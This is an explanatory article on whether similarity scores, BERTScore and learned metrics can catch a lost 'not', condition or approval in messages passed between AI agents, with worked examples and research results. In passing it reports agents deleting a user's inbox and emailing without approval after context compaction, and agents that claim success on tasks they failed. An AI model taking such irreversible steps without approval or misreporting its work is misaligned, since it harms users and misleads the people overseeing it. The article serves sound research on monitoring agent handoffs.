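# Can automatic metrics detect loss of intent between AI agents?

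## What can be lost in a handoff and what a detector has to do

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by opening files, sending email or issuing refunds, and uses the results to decide what to do next. Agents that share a job send each other written messages, and a message can stay on topic while losing a "not", a condition or a limit. The receiving agent may then do exactly what the sender had ruled out. Automatic metrics, which are programs that compare two texts and return a number, offer an easy way to look for these losses before anyone acts on the message. Researchers built most of them for other tasks, such as searching documents or grading translations, and success at those tasks does not show that they can tell a message that was only shortened from one that lost part of its meaning.

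### Why agents work from summaries

A handoff is a message, summary or plan that one agent writes and another acts on. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, traces handoffs to tasks that outlast a single context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and tasks that several agents divide among themselves. When the window fills up, the agent's software usually performs compaction, which is in effect a handoff from the model to itself. The software has the model summarise the work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary.

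Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes splitting a job among subagents, each of which may work through tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Anthropic does not expect larger context windows to make such summaries unnecessary, because models recall information less accurately as the context grows.

Briefs from a lead agent to a subagent are short too. Lecture slides from UT Austin recommend that a brief state an objective, an output, tools and boundaries. In their example, the subagent must find out why a schedule PDF is out of date, without editing files or redesigning the build system. A subagent that received only the objective might well edit files and redesign the build system to fix the PDF.

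The receiver often has only the handoff, so it cannot look up a rule that the writer left out. Longer chains make this worse. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, warn that when A delegates to B and B to C, subtle mismatches of intent can spread quickly because each agent tends to carry out any request that does not trigger a safety filter.

### Intent, and six copies of one instruction

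Intent here means what the sender wants done, together with the conditions, limits and prohibitions on how it is done. A constraint is a part of the intent that restricts actions, such as a required approval or a spending limit. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study side constraints, which can be removed without changing the goal of the task but whose removal makes different behaviour acceptable. Loss of intent is a change in a handoff that would let the receiver do something the sender ruled out, or fail to do what the sender asked. Because this definition depends on actions, intent can survive a complete rewording or be lost through a change to one word.

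Take this instruction, from an agent that handles a shop's complaints to an agent that can issue refunds and send email:

> Refund every order under $50 in the March batch. You must not email customers until Dana approves the wording.

Here are six copies that might reach the second agent.

| Copy | Text | What the receiver does wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful rewording | Give the money back on all purchases below fifty dollars from the March batch. Send buyers no email before Dana signs off on the text. | Nothing |
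| "Not" removed | Refund every order under $50 in the March batch. You must email customers until Dana approves the wording. | Emails customers at once, in wording Dana has not approved, and perhaps stops when the approval arrives |
| Sentence omitted | Refund every order under $50 in the March batch. | Makes the right refunds, then may email customers about them, as a helpful agent would |
| "Must" weakened | Refund every order under $50 in the March batch. You should preferably not email customers until Dana approves the wording. | Weighs the wait against a deadline or a complaint, and may send the email |
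| Amount changed | Refund every order under $500 in the March batch. You must not email customers until Dana approves the wording. | Refunds orders from $50 up to $500 that the sender meant to leave alone |
| Approval changed | Refund every order under $50 in the March batch. You must not email customers until Dana has been told of the wording. | Sends Dana a note and then emails customers, whatever Dana thinks of the text |

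The faithful rewording keeps five of the original's eighteen distinct words, while the copy without "not" keeps seventeen. This is the main difficulty for any score that depends on wording, and it arises in practice because people reverse an instruction by changing a word or two and restate it by writing a new sentence.

Some of the damaged copies would be easier than others for a careful receiver to notice unaided. "You must email customers until Dana approves the wording" is an odd instruction, and a capable model might question it, but a refund limit of $500 looks normal. The copy with the changed amount also keeps the prohibition on email, so a checker that looked only for lost prohibitions would miss the error.

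Weakening is harder to notice because the handoff still mentions the rule. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer who finds that a vendor summary lacks the security approval it needs before anyone shares it. The handoff mentions the approval but calls it a formality that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks for the summary to be sent anyway. The paper distinguishes whether information remains available from whether it still directs action. A detector of lost intent has to measure whether it still directs action, so checking that the handoff contains the word "approval" is not enough.

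The best-known real case of lost intent is an omission. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that an agent had deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue, whom Willison quotes, said compaction had lost the instruction to wait for a go-ahead. When Wang and colleagues staged a similar task, the agent deleted email without approval in 30 of 100 sessions after compaction and in none before it. Deletions and sent emails are hard to undo, and Tomašev and colleagues list sending an external email among the irreversible acts that call for stricter safeguards.

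### Some omissions are right

Agents write handoffs to leave things out, so a detector can't treat every difference from the source as an error. A subagent that reads 40,000 tokens and reports back in 2,000 has dropped 95% of the text, most of it search results and dead ends that nobody needs again. A detector that penalizes missing content will flag good summaries, but ignoring omissions would let through the copy of the refund instruction that lacks its second sentence.

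Whether an omission does harm depends partly on what the receiving agent can do. If the refund agent has no access to email, "Refund every order under $50 in the March batch" is a good handoff, because the agent can't break the missing rule about email. The same handoff is inadequate for an agent with an email account, which could break that rule. Comparing the handoff with the original instructions is therefore not enough to determine whether the omission is harmful.

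It also depends on whether the missing part exists anywhere else. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) took 44 real coding sessions and used a language model to extract the 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, then used a model to check which ones the summary kept. The summaries dropped 19% of the constraints, or 24.5% according to a judge from another model family. They dropped only 6.2% of the requirements about which features to build, but 35.9% of the instructions about how to work and 36.8% of the exclusions, such as parts of the code the agent was not to touch. An agent can often recover a forgotten feature from the files it has already written, but those files don't show what it was told not to touch. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what is needed to continue the task, which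 may leave out constraints that are needed only to continue it correctly.

Anthropic advises developers to tune a compaction prompt to capture every relevant piece of information first, and to trim only afterwards, because a detail's importance may become clear only later. This advice helps the writer of a summary more than it helps a detector, which must judge an omission before it is clear whether the missing detail matters.

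*Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) handles this by scoring shortening and loss separately. It measures how much shorter a handoff is than its source, then rates each rule from the source as preserved (1.0), paraphrased (0.75), weakened (0.35) or absent (0). A short handoff can still score well. Among the refund copies, the faithful rewording, the weakened "must" and the omitted sentence all fit this scale. The scale has no obvious place for a reversed rule or for an approval that has turned into a notification. It also gives a faithful rewording a lower mark than a verbatim copy, although the receiver would act the same way on both.

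Some failures also can't be detected by comparing the handoff with its source. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a power grid and reports that "Substation 7 is now stable", meaning out of danger but still fragile. The message arrives intact, but an agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean repaired and invites residents to resume normal use, which overloads the substation. Liu adds that the writer may never have understood what mattered, in which case the handoff can match the writer's knowledge perfectly and still fail the receiver.

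### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

Three kinds of automatic metric might detect lost intent. Embedding similarity turns each text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. A learned metric is a model trained on human quality ratings, mostly of translations, to predict the rating a person would give. A model judge is a general language model prompted to score the texts or find errors in them.

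A score becomes a detector when someone sets a threshold below which the system flags the handoff instead of passing it on. The detector can then make two kinds of error. A miss is a damaged handoff that it passes on, and a false alarm is a faithful one that it flags.

Small numbers make the rest concrete. Suppose a similarity score rates the six refund copies, plus a seventh that is faithful and nearly verbatim ("Refund all orders under $50..."). The scores are invented:

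| Copy | Condition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly verbatim | faithful | 0.98 |
| Amount changed | damaged | 0.97 |
| "Not" removed | damaged | 0.96 |
| "Must" weakened | damaged | 0.95 |
| Approval changed | damaged | 0.92 |
| Faithful rewording | faithful | 0.80 |
| Sentence omitted | damaged | 0.78 |

With the threshold at 0.90, the detector catches the omitted sentence, misses the other four damaged copies, and wrongly flags the faithful rewording. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of damaged texts caught and the share of faithful texts passed, here 1/5 and 1/2, which gives 0.35. A detector that passes everything or flags everything gets 0.5, so 0.35 is worse than having no detector. With the same scores but a threshold of 0.975, the detector catches all five damaged copies and still flags the rewording, which raises balanced accuracy to 0.75.

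AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that the score ranks a random faithful text above a random damaged one. Two faithful and five damaged copies make ten pairs. The nearly verbatim copy outranks all five damaged ones, and the faithful rewording outranks only the copy with the omitted sentence, so the score ranks 6 of the 10 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.6. Guessing would give 0.5. Without the nearly verbatim copy, the AUROC falls to 1 in 5, or 0.2, because the score ranks most of the damaged copies above the faithful rewording. The choice of faithful examples can therefore determine whether a metric appears slightly better than guessing or worse.

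Values like these occur in practice. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a similarity check from a working agent system on 56 damaged rewrites and 15 faithful ones. The check flagged none of the 71, so its balanced accuracy was 0.5. Frias measured an AUROC of 0.267 on a test set of 30 damaged and 10 faithful rewrites.

### How many flags are right

Even a much better detector can raise mostly false alarms when damage is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 handoffs (5%) have lost some of the intent. A detector catches 80% of damaged handoffs and wrongly flags 10% of faithful ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.85. It catches 40 of the 50 damaged handoffs and misses 10, but it also flags 95 of the 950 faithful ones. Of its 135 flags, 40 are correct, or about 30%.

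In general, if *p* is the share of handoffs with damage, *c* the share of those the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}.$$

With the same detector, fewer than 8 in 100 flags are correct when 1% of handoffs are damaged, and two thirds are correct when 20% are damaged. In the original case, cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% raises the share of correct flags from 30% to about 81%. Catching all 50 damaged handoffs at the old false-alarm rate raises it only to 34%.

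The 5% is an assumption, and the true figure surely varies with the system. The 19% that Salle and colleagues found is a share of constraints, not handoffs, and a summary that has to carry six constraints can lose any of them. The rate may therefore be well above 5% for long sessions with many rules, and below it for short briefs to a subagent.

The same arithmetic applies to real tools in related checking tasks. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests language models as citation checkers, calculates that if 2% of entries are bad, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a detector for agents that report success on a task they have failed. When the detector flags 10% of runs, it finds 72% of these false successes, compared with 13% for the strongest model judge tested. Half of the detector's flags are false alarms, and the paper recommends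 using it to choose which runs a person should look at, not as a monitor that acts alone.

Whether 40 catches justify 95 needless checks depends on what happens after a flag. If a second model rereads the message, the burden is small. If Dana gets all 135 queries, Dana may stop reading them. The 10 misses also matter, because any one of them could be an email to every customer in the March batch.

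### Ranking systems is an easier task

Much of the evidence about automatic metrics concerns their use in comparing whole systems by average score. A metric can do this well and still be nearly useless for detecting damage in single messages. Suppose faithful handoffs score 0.90 on average and damaged ones 0.88, and both sets of scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. The two distributions overlap heavily, and the AUROC is about 0.61. Suppose also that two summarisers write 5,000 handoffs each, and one damages 5% of them while the other damages 25%. Their average scores differ by only 0.004, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.001. The metric will therefore rank the better summariser first practically every time, even though it cannot reliably identify which messages were damaged.

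Averaging cancels scatter of this kind but not bias. If a metric scores faithful rewordings lower than near-copies with a "not" missing, a summariser that rewrites freely and accurately can rank below one that copies the source and drops words. Scoring more handoffs only makes that wrong ranking more certain.

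## How similarity scores and learned metrics are computed, and why a small edit can disappear

An embedding score can rank a copy with a missing "not" above a faithful rewording, and simple arithmetic explains most of this effect. Part of that arithmetic also applies to BERTScore, which compares texts token by token. Learned metrics can avoid the effect, but they have another weakness that comes from the human ratings they are trained to predict.

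### From a text to one number

An embedding model splits the text into tokens and gives each token a vector, often a few hundred numbers long. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, then repeatedly updates each vector using the vectors of the other tokens, so "email" in "must not email" ends up with a different vector from "email" in "must email".

Pooling turns this list of vectors into one. *Sentence-BERT* (2019), by Reimers and Gurevych, adapted the language model BERT to produce a single vector per sentence. *DefSent* (2021) describes its three options: take the vector of a special token at the start, average the vectors of all tokens, or take the largest value in each position. With averaging, a text whose *n* tokens have vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$ gets the embedding

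$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i.$$

The score for two texts with embeddings *u* and *v* is their cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The model encodes each text separately. That makes search fast, because a system can store millions of vectors in advance and compare a new query with all of them. But if pooling has blurred a detail, the comparison can't recover it.

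### A toy model

Suppose every distinct token has its own direction, at right angles to all the others, and every token vector has length 1. Let a text's embedding be the sum of its distinct tokens. If one text has *a* distinct tokens, another has *b*, and they share *s*, the dot product is *s* and the vectors have lengths √*a* and √*b*, so

$$\cos = \frac{s}{\sqrt{ab}}.$$

Adding "not" to a text of 30 distinct tokens gives a similarity score of √(30/31), or 0.984. A faithful rewording of the same length that shares 10 of the 30 tokens scores 10/30, or 0.333. Any threshold low enough to accept the rewording also accepts the reversal. With a threshold of 0.90, an added "not" goes undetected in any text of five or more distinct tokens.

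An omission of a given length lowers the score less in a longer text. Deleting a 12-token constraint from a brief of 600 distinct tokens lowers the score from 1 to √(588/600), or 0.990. In general, deleting a small share of the text lowers the score by about half that share, so losing 2% of the tokens lowers it by about 1%. Deleting a 12-token greeting would lower the score by the same amount.

With each word as one token, the toy scores the six copies of the refund instruction, which has 18 distinct words, like this:

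| Copy | Distinct words | Shared with the original | Toy cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" removed | 17 | 17 | 0.972 |
| Amount changed | 18 | 17 | 0.944 |
| "Must" weakened | 19 | 17 | 0.919 |
| Approval changed | 21 | 17 | 0.874 |
| Sentence omitted | 9 | 9 | 0.707 |
| Faithful rewording | 22 | 5 | 0.251 |

The only faithful copy ranks last, so the AUROC is 0. Omitting the sentence lowers the score noticeably only because that sentence is half of a very short instruction.

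The toy also ignores word order. "Dana must email the customers" and "The customers must email Dana" get a cosine of exactly 1.

### Where real encoders differ

In a real encoder, words with related meanings point in similar directions, so a rewording scores much higher than in the toy. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) pairs the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with a negated version of the headline. The toy gives the paraphrase 0.67 and the negation 0.94, assuming that the negation only adds "not". The encoder gte-base-en-v1.5 gives 0.82 and 0.94, which narrows the gap by more than half but still ranks the negation above the paraphrase. Of the nine encoders in the example, eight scored the negation higher and one scored a tie.

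Context can also help. Since "not" can change the vectors of the words around it, a reversal can move the pooled vector by more than one word's share. How far it moves depends on training. Reimers and Gurevych trained on two datasets that label one sentence as following from another, contradicting it or neutral to it, so representing negation helps in predicting the labels. But during that training, a small classifier takes both embeddings and the difference between them as input, and it can detect a contradiction from a few positions in the vectors while the overall cosine stays high.

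Many encoders are also built and compared with human similarity ratings in mind, and the usual rating scale mostly measures topic. Cao presents the scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where a pair on different topics gets 0 and a pair that is roughly equivalent but differs in some important information gets 0.6. Negation has no clear place on this scale, so an encoder that gives "email customers" and "do not email customers" a fairly high score may be following this scale.

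Unrelated texts score 0 in the toy example, but rarely in practice. For sentence pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2, most of the encoders Cao tested gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, and the E5 family gave 0.6 to 1. A score of 0.85 could therefore mean close agreement from one encoder and very little from another, so you can't simply reuse one encoder's threshold for another.

Cao also found that the vectors contain more information about negation than plain cosine uses. Cao measured how much each position in the vector helped rank a paraphrase above a negation, then gave the helpful positions more weight without changing the encoders. Across eight encoders, average accuracy at picking the paraphrase over the negation rose modestly, from 77.3% to 81.9%, while the correlation with human similarity ratings fell slightly, from 0.866 to 0.857.

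### Why one vector and one threshold struggle

*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral and colleagues, 2026) argues that this trade-off is built into the method. It relies on a proof in *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025) about CLIP, a model that places images and captions in one vector space.

The proof begins with what makes such a space useful for search. An item that contains two things should lie close to each of them and far from everything else. If the things have unit vectors $x_1, \dots, x_M$, the best unit vector *e* for an item containing the first two maximises

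$$e \cdot x_1 + e \cdot x_2 - \sum_{j=3}^{M} e \cdot x_j = e \cdot \Big(2x_1 + 2x_2 - \sum_{j=1}^{M} x_j\Big).$$

If the vectors spread evenly in all directions, the last sum is close to zero, and the best *e* points along $x_1 + x_2$. The toy example assumed that a text is the sum of its parts, whereas here the sum follows from the requirements of search.

A sum of vectors doesn't record which words belong together. Kang and colleagues consider a red car and a black ball. The vector for "red car" must stay close to the one for "car", so it is roughly "car" with a small shift towards "red", and "black ball" works the same way. Adding the two gives car, ball, a bit of red and a bit of black, which is also the total for a black car and a red ball. An instruction to refund the March orders and hold the April ones has the same problem, because swapping the months leaves the sum unchanged.

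Negation causes a different conflict. Kang and colleagues require a text and its negation to be less similar than any other pair. Together with their other conditions, this forces "not *x*" to be the exact opposite of *x*. But then two negated statements are as similar as the two positive ones, since (−*x*)·(−*y*) = *x*·*y*. They want the negated pair to be more similar than the positive pair, because "not a car" and "not a ball" are both true of nearly everything.

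Ralev and colleagues apply this to systems that store one vector per text and compare texts only by cosine, without access to individual words. They argue that if the encoder keeps texts close to their topics, no fixed margin will separate faithful rewordings from all pairs that differ only in a negation, in who does what to whom, or in which word a modifier attaches to. Any threshold would then miss some changes in meaning or flag some faithful rewordings.

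This is weaker than a proof that embeddings can't detect lost intent. Ralev and colleagues call their theorem informal and refer to Kang and colleagues for the full proof, which concerns images and captions. The theorem implies that troublesome pairs exist, but doesn't establish how common they are. Its condition on negation is also stricter than a handoff detector needs. The similarity between "email customers" and "do not email customers" has to fall below the detector's threshold, but it doesn't have to be lower than the similarity between "email customers" and an unrelated text. A real transformer also need not place a sentence exactly at the sum of its parts. The argument is most convincing as an account of how topic, word order and negation compete to determine a single angle, while search rewards matching topics.

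Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, observed this competition inside CLIP. They split the vector of a query such as "no umbrella" into a part built from the concept "umbrella" and a remainder. Ranking images by the remainder alone put an image without the object above one with it 68% of the time, so the encoder had represented the "no". Ranking by the full score did so only 12% of the time, because the concept part outweighed the remainder. Amplifying the remainder raised the figure to about 66%. For "neither A nor B", the remainder pointed the wrong way, and amplifying it did not help. These results are for image ranking, and text encoders may weight the two parts differently.

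### What it costs to train for small edits

The obvious remedy is to train the encoder on small edits that change the meaning. Ralev and colleagues tested this by training two versions of each of four encoders. They trained the first version on 100,000 examples from Natural Questions, a set of search questions with answers. For the second, 19% of the training examples were near-misses, which pair a sentence with a copy whose negation, word order or spatial relation has been changed.

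Search got worse in every case. On NanoBEIR, a collection of small search tests, the quality score for the top ten results fell by 8–9% for three small encoders and by 40%, from 0.543 to 0.324, for the larger GTE-ModernBERT-base. In return, the similarity between originals and near-misses dropped clearly for negation and spatial changes, but less clearly for changes in word order and attachment.

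The size of the loss may be partly due to the training recipe. A typical run took about four minutes, and longer or more careful training might lose less. In each near-miss example, the text that the model learned to keep close to the original sentence was an exact copy of it. Those examples therefore trained the model to push edits away but didn't include rewordings that it should keep close. A handoff detector needs to learn from both.

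A team that only wants to check handoffs could accept the loss and use a separate encoder for search. But most teams use a general-purpose encoder, whose developers have good reason not to accept it.

### BERTScore: matching tokens instead of texts

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, skip the pooling. Their metric keeps a vector for every token and pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text. Let the original have tokens *x* and the handoff tokens *y*, with all vectors scaled to length 1. Then

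$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{i} \max_{j}\, x_i \cdot y_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j} \max_{i}\, x_i \cdot y_j, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

Recall, *R*, averages how well the handoff covers each token of the original. Precision, *P*, averages how well the original supports each token of the handoff. If the handoff omits a sentence, its remaining tokens still match well, so precision stays high and only recall falls. Precision is more useful for detecting additions, such as a permission the sender never gave. F1 combines the two, which makes an omission harder to detect.

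Two of the refund copies are easy to score by hand. Suppose a word scores 1 when matched with itself, and a word with no counterpart scores 0.5 with its closest match. Real BERTScore values would differ, because the same word has different vectors in different contexts. The original has 19 words, counting "the" twice.

| Copy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not" removed | 18/18 = 1.000 | (18 + 0.5)/19 = 0.974 | 0.987 |
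| Sentence omitted | 9/9 = 1.000 | (10 + 9 × 0.5)/19 = 0.763 | 0.866 |

In the second row, ten words of the original have an exact match in the nine-word handoff, because both occurrences of "the" in the original can match the same "the" in the handoff.

Recall drops clearly when the sentence is missing but barely changes when "not" is missing. The faithful rewording has exact matches for only six of the 19 words. The other 13 would need an average similarity of 0.96 to equal the recall of the copy without "not", which is unlikely with pairs like "approves" and "signs off". As with cosine, omissions are harder to detect in longer texts. If a 600-token brief loses a 12-token constraint, recall is still (588 + 12 × 0.5)/600, or 0.99. Yet even a good summary of a long session has low recall.

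Zhang and colleagues offer two adjustments. One rescales the score so that random pairs of sentences score near 0. If the random baseline in the hand calculation were 0.5, the two recalls would become 0.947 and 0.526. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change their ranking, so it doesn't improve a detector whose threshold is adjusted to match.

The other gives rare words more weight, using the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain the word. This can make a lost negation even harder to detect. If "not" appears in one sentence in five and "Dana" in one in a thousand, their weights are 1.6 and 6.9. Losing "Dana" would then count more than four times as much as losing the "not" that prohibits the email.

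Token matching is also poor at detecting changes in word order, because a token can match its counterpart anywhere in the other text. Ralev and colleagues tested the recall formula, known in search as MaxSim. It ranked relevant documents well but scored their near-misses as almost identical to the originals. A small transformer separated them much better after training on such pairs, using the full grid of token similarities, including the position of each match. The token vectors evidently hold useful information that is lost when only the best match is kept.

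### Learned metrics: what goes in and what comes out

A learned metric uses a trained model instead of the fixed formula. To score a translation, the model takes the translation as input and may also use the original text (the source), a trusted translation (the reference), or both.

*BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh, 2020) rates a candidate sentence by comparing it with a reference. It feeds both sentences into BERT together, takes the vector of the special first token, and passes it through one linear layer that outputs a rating. Training minimises the squared difference between that output and the human rating. Because BERT processes the sentences together, each word can affect how the model represents the words in the other sentence. The limits on comparing two separately computed vectors therefore don't apply, and the model could in principle learn to detect that a "not" in one sentence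 has no counterpart in the other.

Human ratings were scarce, so Sellam and colleagues first trained their model on about 6.5 million altered Wikipedia sentences. They made these by filling in masked words, translating sentences into another language and back, and dropping words at random. The model learned to predict several automatic scores for each pair of original and altered sentences, including word overlap, BERTScore and the output of an entailment model. The entailment output measures contradiction most directly, but the model was also trained to predict scores that hardly change when a "not" is removed.

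COMET, from Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, takes source, reference and translation. It encodes and pools the three texts separately, much as an embedding model does, and then combines the vectors. With *s*, *r* and *h* for the source, reference and translation, the input to the final network is

$$[\,h;\; r;\; h \odot s;\; h \odot r;\; |h - s|;\; |h - r|\,],$$

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors position by position. This gives COMET more to work with than cosine, since the network can learn that a small difference in certain positions matters a great deal. It still can't recover a distinction that pooling has erased.

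COMETKiwi scores translations without a reference. In *CometKiwi*, Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) feed the source and translation together into one encoder and predict a sentence score. Some versions also learn to tag each translated word as OK or BAD, which could point a reader to a changed amount. An omitted sentence leaves no word to tag, so it can show up only in the overall score. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) describes larger models built later on the same design.

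Google's MetricX can use the source, the reference or both. In *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained one model of 13 billion parameters on a mixture of all three kinds of example. For its successor, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) turned the language model Gemma 3 into an encoder, averaged its token vectors and added a layer that outputs the score. The model reads all the texts together before this averaging, so a mismatch between them can already have changed the token vectors.

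These designs don't fit handoffs well. Handoffs have no reference text, so a developer would have to put the original instruction in the reference slot, or in the source slot of a model designed for a source in another language. MetricX-24 accepts at most 512 tokens per segment, so the 600-token brief would not fit. Translations are also supposed to carry over everything in the source, while most handoffs are not.

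### What a human rating teaches

These models can learn only the differences in quality that their training ratings capture. Translation researchers use several kinds of rating. In direct assessment, mostly non-expert raters give each translation a number from 0 to 100. In MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), professional translators mark individual errors, and a formula adds these up into a score. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) collected MQM annotations for over 100,000 translated segments and found that crowd workers' ratings correlated poorly with the MQM scores.

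MQM ratings are better training data for this purpose, but they still add different kinds of error into one score. In the version that Juraska and colleagues describe for MetricX-25, a minor error generally counts 1 point and a major error 5, and lower scores are better. Suppose one copy of the refund instruction is fluent but has lost its "not", and a rater marks one major error. Another copy is faithful but has six clumsy phrases, each marked as a minor error. The reversed copy scores 5 and the faithful one 6, so a metric that predicted the ratings perfectly would rank the reversed copy higher, even though following it would send the email.

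The MQM data behind COMET has a third severity level, critical, which counts as much as ten minor errors. The MQM score covers style and fluency as well as accuracy, and the error total is divided by the length of the sentence. A critical error in a 600-word text therefore lowers the score about a thirtieth as much as it would in the 19-word refund instruction, even though customers get the same email in both cases.

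Reversals have even less influence on training when they are rare. Suppose 20 of 10,000 rated translations contain a reversal worth 5 points, and a metric is typically off by 2 points. If the metric misses all 20 reversals completely, its mean squared error rises from 4 to about 4.05. Increasing its typical error on the other translations from 2.00 to 2.01 would have about the same effect. Training therefore puts little pressure on the metric to catch reversals, especially if catching them makes ordinary predictions slightly worse.

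MetricX-24 shows that a learned metric can miss omissions, and that the fix can be small. Juraska and colleagues shortened translations by deleting a sentence or, when there was only one, cutting 20–80% of the words from the end. A model whose final training used only MQM ratings rated the complete version as better 68.75% of the time. Adding synthetic examples of this and other faults to the training raised that to 96.25%. The final stage used only one synthetic example of each kind for every 5,000 rated translations.

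Juraska and colleagues made the training and test examples by the same method, and most of the cuts were large, so the result doesn't show that MetricX would detect 12 tokens missing from 600. Synthetic examples also didn't help with missing end punctuation, where accuracy stayed at about 84%. The researchers suspect that some of those examples had misleading labels. None of their categories covers a removed "not", a changed amount or a weakened "must", so MetricX-24 can detect these only through what it learned from the ordinary ratings.

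## Sentence pairs with similar wording and different meaning

To test whether a similarity score detects a change in meaning, researchers make a small edit that changes what a sentence means, such as removing "not", and score the two versions against each other. They have tested word order, negation, antonyms and, less often, numbers and hedges. Most similarity scores fall only slightly after such edits. How far they fall depends on the model's training data and on what the researchers compare the edited sentence with.

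### PAWS and word order

Paraphrase detectors, which decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, could once do well by counting shared words. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) traced this to the training data. Quora Question Pairs, a standard set of 400,000 pairs from the website Quora, had only about 1,000 pairs made of exactly the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. A model trained on it had few examples from which to learn that "flights from New York to Florida" differs from "flights from Florida to New York".

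Zhang and colleagues built a harder set of sentence pairs in two ways. For word swapping, software labelled each word by type, such as adjective or place name, and refilled every position with a word of the same type from the same sentence. The researchers used a language model to choose the most natural result, and dropped sentences to which it gave a much lower probability than the original. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" turned into "Can a good person become bad?" For back-translation, they translated sentences into German and back, and kept versions that used nearly the same words, often in a different order. Five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the pairs on which at least four agreed.

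Swapping words changed the meaning in 88% of the Wikipedia pairs, and back-translation kept it in 95%. The finished set has 108,463 pairs. Sentences in a pair share most of their words whether or not their meanings match, so counting shared words no longer helps tell the two kinds of pair apart.

After training on ordinary Quora pairs, BERT classified 90.5% of new ordinary pairs correctly but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so BERT did roughly as well as a program that calls every pair a paraphrase. Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS pairs to 85.0% without lowering its accuracy on ordinary pairs. With the same added data, a simpler model that used only single words and adjacent word pairs improved from 29.0% to 30.0% on PAWS pairs.

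The Wikipedia pairs allow a rough comparison between cosine similarity and reading both sentences together. Two of the models encoded each sentence separately and called a pair a paraphrase if the cosine exceeded 0.5. The model that counts words reached 55.8% accuracy, about what it would get by always answering "no". An older kind of network that reads words in sequence reached 71.1%, or 80.8% after extra training on automatically labelled pairs. BERT, which reads both sentences together, reached 90.4%, or 91.9% with the same extra training. A cosine score can evidently reflect some differences in word order. BERT is also a much stronger model in other respects, so the use of cosine may not fully explain the remaining gap.

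BERT is small by today's standards, so these scores are a poor guide to current systems. But the reason it failed is still relevant, because any model can learn to assume that sentences with the same words mean the same thing if it rarely sees counterexamples in training.

### Planted negations

In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2019), Blagec, Xu and colleagues trained embedding models on 1.7 million biomedical articles. Scores from their best single model correlated well with experts' similarity ratings (0.819 over 100 sentence pairs). They then negated 13 sentences by hand, replaced keywords with antonyms in 7 more, and compared the resulting scores with those of 11 pairs that the experts had rated highly similar.

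All six models gave the negated and antonym pairs a higher average cosine similarity than the highly similar pairs. The gap was largest for one version of the Paragraph Vector model (0.936 for negated pairs and 0.568 for similar ones) and smallest for a version of fastText (0.945 and 0.938). Blagec and colleagues ran no significance test because they had so few pairs. Their comparison also doesn't separate the effect of meaning from that of wording, because each negated pair was two versions of one sentence, while each similar pair came from two different passages. Frias later used a matched design to separate the two effects.

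The HEROS test set comes closer to a fair comparison. In *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) changed each of 1,000 Reddit sentences in six ways. In a sentence that called something "illegal", for example, they replaced that word with a synonym ("illegitimate"), an antonym ("legal"), a misspelling or a random word, or negated the sentence in one of two places. Every version, including the faithful one with the synonym, shares nearly all its words with the original.

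A synonym replaces a word, while "not" usually adds one, so the two edits change the cosine by slightly different amounts. In the toy model from the previous section, adding "not" to a sentence of 13 distinct words gives a cosine of 0.964, and replacing one word gives 0.923. Real encoders place synonyms close together, which should shrink that difference.

Chiang and colleagues tested 60 encoders and found that training data mattered most. Encoders trained only on questions and answers hardly reacted to negation, perhaps because a negated answer still answers the question. Those trained on paraphrases and entailment data, which labels some pairs as contradictions, reacted strongly to negations and antonyms, except for one very small model. Encoders trained on a mixture of 1.17 billion pairs, only 0.24% of which were entailment data, were much less sensitive, and most of them placed a sentence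 closer to its negation than to a version with a synonym.

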